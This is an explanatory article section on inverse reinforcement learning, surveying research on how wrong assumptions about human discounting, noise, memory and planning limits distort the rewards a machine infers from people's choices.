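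Truthful answers can still be unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, and Laidlaw and Russell warn that people may misjudge options they know only from a description. Someone who finds reading health plans tiring may also find the question tiring and answer it carelessly. A machine could check the answer against a method with different weaknesses, such as the $20 charge.

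Where ambiguity remains, the machine can keep a range of answers instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) takes this approach, deriving a set of utilities and information costs that fit people's choices. Suppose a machine could establish only that a full point of quality is worth between $500 and $5,000 to the health-plan reader. It could not decide whether to recommend the plan that costs $600 more, because that plan is worth buying only if a point is worth over $2,000. If the plan cost only $100 more, the machine could recommend it without resolving the ambiguity, because the improvement is worth at least $150.

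## How wrong models of people distort inferred rewards

Keeping a range of possible answers protects a machine only if the range includes the true one. A model of a person is misspecified when none of its settings matches the process that produced the person's choices. More data can then increase the machine's confidence in a wrong answer. Nobody has a complete account of how people think, so every model of how people choose is probably misspecified to some degree. The practical question is how much a given error in the model can distort the inferred rewards.

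### A lunch that Alice did not plan

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gave an early example. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. One possible reason is hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d steps away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Suppose lunch at the café is worth 10 points to her and donuts are worth 6 (both figures are invented).

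| Where Alice is | Donuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 4 steps from the shop and 6 from the café | 6/5 = 1.2 | 10/7 = **1.4** |
| At the shop door, 2 steps from the café | 6/1 = **6** | 10/3 = 3.3 |

Alice prefers the café when she sets out and doesn't expect to change her mind at the door of the donut shop. Beth, who has the same tastes but knows her own weakness, would take a route one step longer that avoids the shop, since the café would still be worth 10/8, or 1.25. A machine that assumes people plan consistently, apart from random slips, will infer that Alice likes donuts more than the café, and watching her for a year would only strengthen this mistake. If it books her lunches on that basis, she gets 6 points a day instead of 10.

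Evans and colleagues built a model that infers tastes, false beliefs and discounting together. Given three simulated lunches, two at a donut shop and one at the café by the long route, the model inferred a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. A model without inconsistent planning inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the café visit to noise. When 50 people judged the same lunches, 54% said the person preferred the café, which is not a clear majority given the 7-point margin of error. Agreement with human judges is also weaker evidence than agreement with known preferences.

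Adding discounting to the model also gives the modeller new choices. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), preferences can reverse in this way unless each step of delay reduces value by the same proportion. For any other kind of discounting, the modeller can describe how a person plans in several ways, and Alice and Beth are examples of two of them.

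In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming the exponential choice rule harmed reward inference far more than changing the kind of irrationality did when the machine had the correct model of each kind. One simulated person could look only a few steps ahead and walked to the only reward within that range. Because the machine did not account for this limit, it inferred that a more distant reward could not be much better.

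### Wrong choice rules that do little harm

Some errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which ones, for machines that infer rewards from sequences of actions. They call the person's real choice rule g and the machine's assumed rule f. With unlimited data, the machine sees the behaviour g(R), where R is the true reward function, and settles on some reward function R′ for which

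f(R′) = g(R).

The assumed rule is robust to the error if every R′ that satisfies this equation is equivalent to R. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker requires the same behaviour to be best under both R′ and R, and the stronger requires R′ and R to rank all possible behaviours in the same order.

| Assumed choice rule | Errors that leave the best behaviour right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
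|---|---|---|
| The person always takes a best action | None | None |
| Exponential rule | Any, provided that the person takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes | Only a wrong β |

Under a third common rule, people maximise reward plus a bonus for unpredictability. This rule preserves the whole ranking only if the error is in the size of the bonus.

The exponential rule can therefore be quite inaccurate without preventing the machine from learning what is best for a person. For example, the machine can still learn this if the rule implies that the person will take the best action 90% of the time, but they take it 60% of the time for reasons unrelated to the rule. However, the best action must be the person's most frequent one in every situation. Alice fails this condition at the shop door, where her most frequent action is the worse one, and so does anyone whose shortcut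 usually gives the wrong answer to a particular kind of problem. Resource-rational models try to explain these cases, but the theorem does not cover them.

Skalse and Abate also found that, under any of the standard rules, an error about how much people discount the future or about the effects of their actions can yield a reward function that doesn't lead to exactly the right behaviour. They presumed that the behaviour would at least be similar if the error were small.

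### Small errors with large effects

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if they rank all ways of behaving identically, 1 if the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the machine is even slightly wrong about a person's discount factor, there is no guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward function and the person's true one will be below 0.5.

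The commuter who walks to a café through a station shows how this happens. Suppose the machine assumes that a point received one step later is worth 0.90 points now. It can then add 90 points for entering the station and subtract 100 for leaving without changing its predictions, because

90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0.

If the commuter's real discount factor is 0.91, the same adjustment makes the station route 1 point worse (90 − 91). Adding 900 and subtracting 1,000 makes it 10 points worse (900 − 910). The machine can't distinguish between these reward functions, so it may choose one under which the commuter should avoid a station they like.

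An error about the consequences of actions can also distort inferred rewards. A person crossing ice who tries to step right might be equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. Their reward function may give 1 point for each of these moves, or it may subtract 1 point for moving straight right and give 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1 point, so the person behaves the same way under either. A machine that wrongly assumes firm footing considers only the straight step, so it would favor stepping right under the first reward function and avoid it under the second.

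These are worst cases, and the first depends on enormous rewards that nearly cancel out. If no hidden reward of this kind exceeds 10 points, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the value of the station route by at most 0.1 points. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their results, as long as the true one stays within the limits. Such a limit is another fairly mild assumption about what people want.

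Their scale also makes some errors look worse than they are. Someone who chooses A 50.1% of the time and someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences, so their distance is 1, but getting either preference backwards would leave that person barely worse off. Requiring all reward functions to have a certain size does not remove this problem, since most of that size can come from rewards that cancel out.

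### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, although they also began with a worst case. They measure the error in a model as the average of

ln(real probability of an action / assumed probability),

taken over what the person really does. They proved that when actions can vary continuously, even a tiny error by this measure can put the inferred reward more than half of the possible squared distance from the true one.

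A person setting a slider between 0 and 1 illustrates the proof. Suppose they like low settings but, one time in a thousand, put the slider within a trillionth of 0.9. The machine's model leaves out this quirk, but its error is only about 0.02. If the machine sees a single setting of 0.9, it infers that the person likes high settings. Someone who knew about the quirk would infer the opposite, because the quirk makes that exact setting about a billion times more probable. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, since the proof places the quirk at exactly the actions the machine happens to observe.

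Their positive result rules out such quirks by requiring choices to respond smoothly to rewards. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, a further rise cannot make it more attractive again. If θ is the number that describes the person's reward function, then

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model.

Here c is the minimum curvature of the log probability of a choice as a function of θ, under both the real rule and the assumed one. The theorem concerns an average over the data the machine might receive.

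Suppose θ is how much someone prefers A to B, and the machine assumes the exponential rule with a β of 1. If the true θ is 1, the rule predicts that the person will choose A 73% of the time, but habit raises the real figure to 80%. The machine therefore infers a θ of ln(0.80/0.20), or 1.39, which is 0.39 too high. The error in the model is about 0.013. If preferences can only lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.077 and the theorem limits the typical error in θ to 0.58, which is a useful limit. If they can lie anywhere between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0045 and the limit rises to 2.4, although the actual error is still 0.39.

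The guarantee can be even looser for sequences of actions. Hong and colleagues give a correct formula that limits the error in the model when the machine has the wrong discount factor, but the limit can be too high to reassure anyone relying on the machine. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit is 11. An error of that size would mean that the person's typical action was about 60,000 times as probable as the model implied.

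The two groups disagree mainly because Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which excludes the cancelling rewards in the station. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems. They also criticize measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two reward functions can be close together and still lead to opposite behavior. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and give a simple navigation problem in which their smoothness condition fails.

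Their experiments are more encouraging than the formulas. Simulated people moved through grids where an unintended move happened 30% of the time, and they either underestimated this risk or undervalued later rewards. The error in the inferred reward stayed small whenever the model of these people was nearly right. The researchers then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The researchers knew the true reward because they had chosen where to put the pad, and the machine only had to infer its position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred position became more accurate as the assumed model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards a program trained to imitate these players.

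This is one of the few tests with human data and a known reward, but it was easy. The machine had to infer a single number, and each new model was a mixture of the old one and the correct one. Psychologists improving a real model do not know the correct one, so they may fix one mistake and leave another that used to offset it.

### Learning the mistakes along with the reward

Researchers could have a machine learn a model of people's mistakes instead of choosing one themselves. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network that takes a grid and a set of rewards and returns a plan. They simulated the people, so they knew the true rewards. The 12 kinds of simulated people included optimal planners, two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, planners who saw only nearby rewards, and planners who were too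 confident or too cautious, each with and without random choices.

Shah and colleagues tried two ways of separating the planner from the rewards. In one method, the machine received 7,000 plans together with the rewards behind them, learned how the person planned, and then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more plans. In the other, it was given no rewards. It started with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted this planner and its estimates of the rewards together. Both methods assume that a person plans the same way on similar tasks.

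The researchers scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred rewards. The method with some known rewards averaged 89.5% of the maximum and the other averaged 86.4%. Both learned the mistakes, and both scored higher than the same network trained with a wrong assumption about them, which scored 79.7% when it assumed the exponential rule and 67.0% when it assumed optimal choice.

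But a neural network plans only approximately, and this sometimes lowered its performance. For naive discounters like Alice who made no random choices, an exact planner that wrongly assumed near-optimal behaviour earned 96.1%, compared with 91.1% for the network that had learned from known rewards. For people who followed the exponential rule, the exact planner earned only 8.7%, compared with 91.4% for the network. An exact model with a modest bias may therefore be preferable to a flexible one, but an exact model that doesn't allow for randomness can do far worse. Better networks might change the first comparison.

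### Thinking budgets and failing memories

A compromise is to assume the general form of the limit and learn its size. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, model a person as running a procedure that gets closer to the best choice with every step, and infer both what the person wants and how many steps the person takes. For example, a chess player who looks two moves ahead will avoid a trap that closes in two moves but fall into one that closes in four, whereas a model that attributes mistakes to random error would predict some mistakes with both traps.

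Jacob and colleagues tested the approach by inferring goals from routes, inferring intended meanings from what people said, and predicting moves in human chess games. It performed at least as well as the exponential rule. The inferred budgets also correlated with chess players' skill, which suggests they measure something real. Still, the chess result provides little evidence about value learning, because it tested predictions of players' next moves, and there is little doubt about their main goal.

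Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, simulate a person with limited memory. The person looks at an object in one room, walks down a corridor, and has to choose the exit marked with the same object. At every step, they may forget what they saw. Someone who never forgets takes one look and goes straight to the right exit. With a 40% chance of forgetting, the person learns to look for longer, and with a 70% chance, they sometimes turn back to check. Someone who always forgets does not look and picks an exit at random.

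A program estimated the chance of forgetting from these movements, with an average error of less than 0.01 after 100 steps. Early on, it sometimes could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because both led to similar movements. Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant that gave no help to people with good memories, reminded moderately forgetful people of the object, and told the most forgetful people which way to go.

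The program was given the reward, though, along with the layout and the form of memory decay, so it had to infer only the decay rate. The simulated people also followed the same model that the program used to interpret them, so the model was never misspecified. If the reward had been unknown, turning back could have meant either that the person had forgotten the object or that they liked the room.

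### Predicting choices without explaining them

Another strategy is to drop explicit limits and train a flexible program on as many human choices as possible. The neural network trained on more than 10,000 pairs of gambles is one example. In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues extended this idea to many tasks at once by training Centaur, a language model, on millions of choices from psychology experiments. Such programs may be excellent forward models, but predicting choices well is not enough to identify which parts of a choice reflect what a person wants and which are mistakes.

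Ho and Griffiths report that a mixture of classic psychological theories eventually predicted people's choices between gambles as well as the unrestricted network did, with far less data. The theories contain utility functions but the network need not, so equal accuracy cannot establish what people's utilities are.

Shah and colleagues' simulations contain a starker case. The table shows their results for people who planned perfectly. The middle column gives the share of moves each method predicted correctly after the researchers rearranged the grid's walls.

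| Method | Moves predicted | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | **72.4%** | 2.6% |
| The same, but starting from an optimal planner | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Planner learned first, from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner, assuming near-optimal choice | 25.7% | **98.1%** |

The network that learned its planner from scratch predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted. It was free to divide the behaviour between planner and rewards in any way that fit, so its rewards work only with its own planner. The exact planner predicted worst, yet the rewards inferred with it captured nearly everything people wanted. Its low score overstates its failure, because several moves are often equally good and a person takes only one of them. These tests used small simulated grids, and better prediction may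 well go with better inferred rewards elsewhere, but that is not guaranteed.

Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A program could correctly predict each time this person smokes. But if it assumed the person wants to do whatever it predicts, it would keep supplying cigarettes.

Flexible predictors can still help to find mistakes in an explicit model. Ho and Griffiths describe work by Mayank Agrawal and colleagues on the Moral Machine, a collection of more than 10 million judgements about which pedestrians a driverless car should hit in an unavoidable crash. The researchers used a network to find what a simpler model had missed, then added features to the simpler model until it predicted about as well. Someone must still decide whether each feature reflects a value or an error, because both improve the predictions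 in the same way. Most people would call it a value if judgements depended on the number of pedestrians, but an error if they depended on which group appeared on the left of the screen.

### Checking a choice likelihood

Shah and colleagues' first method is to study how someone thinks on tasks where researchers already know what the person wants. For example, researchers could pay people to remember objects and measure how quickly they forget. If someone with a good memory later turns back to look at a room, forgetting is an unlikely reason. The method's weakness is that it assumes people think the same way on both tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may use some shortcuts for only one kind of problem.

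Separate measurements will also be uncertain, and the machine's conclusions should reflect that uncertainty. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely. If the commuter's discount factor could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95 and hidden rewards are no larger than 10 points, a machine that assumes 0.90 could misjudge the station route by up to half a point. It should then ignore any inferred preference between routes smaller than half a point.

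A model should also predict behaviour under changed conditions that were not used to fit it. Suppose Alice could order lunch before leaving home. If she is giving in to temptation, she should order from the café, and if she likes donuts more, she should order donuts. Similarly, an assistant could remind the person in the corridor which object they saw. Someone who was turning back because they had forgotten should no longer turn back, while someone who likes the room still should. Alice's order would not prove that her plans deserve more weight than her cravings, which is a judgement about her interests that predictions cannot settle.

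Researchers should make these predictions with several models that make different assumptions about how people think, since changing the settings of one model will not reveal that its form is wrong. Evans and colleagues found a good range of alternative models by asking people to explain Alice's route. Some said she was tempted; others suggested she did not know about a nearer donut shop or preferred the one she chose. If every model fails on the new test, the machine should not rely on whichever failed least.

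The machine also shouldn't let a small advantage in prediction decide between the two models. Suppose one model gives Alice's actual choices a typical probability of 0.73 and the other gives them 0.70. After 100 choices, Bayes' rule favours the first by (0.73/0.70)<sup>100</sup>, or about 66 to 1, even if both are wrong. Now suppose the first implies that donuts are worth 2 points more to her than the café, and the second that the café is worth 4 points more. If the machine weights the models equally, the café is better by 1 point on average, but at 66 to 1 the donuts are better by 1.9. A difference of three percentage points in prediction would therefore reverse its decision about her lunch. Until evidence like the advance order distinguishes the two models, the machine has good reason to keep considering both and let Alice choose.
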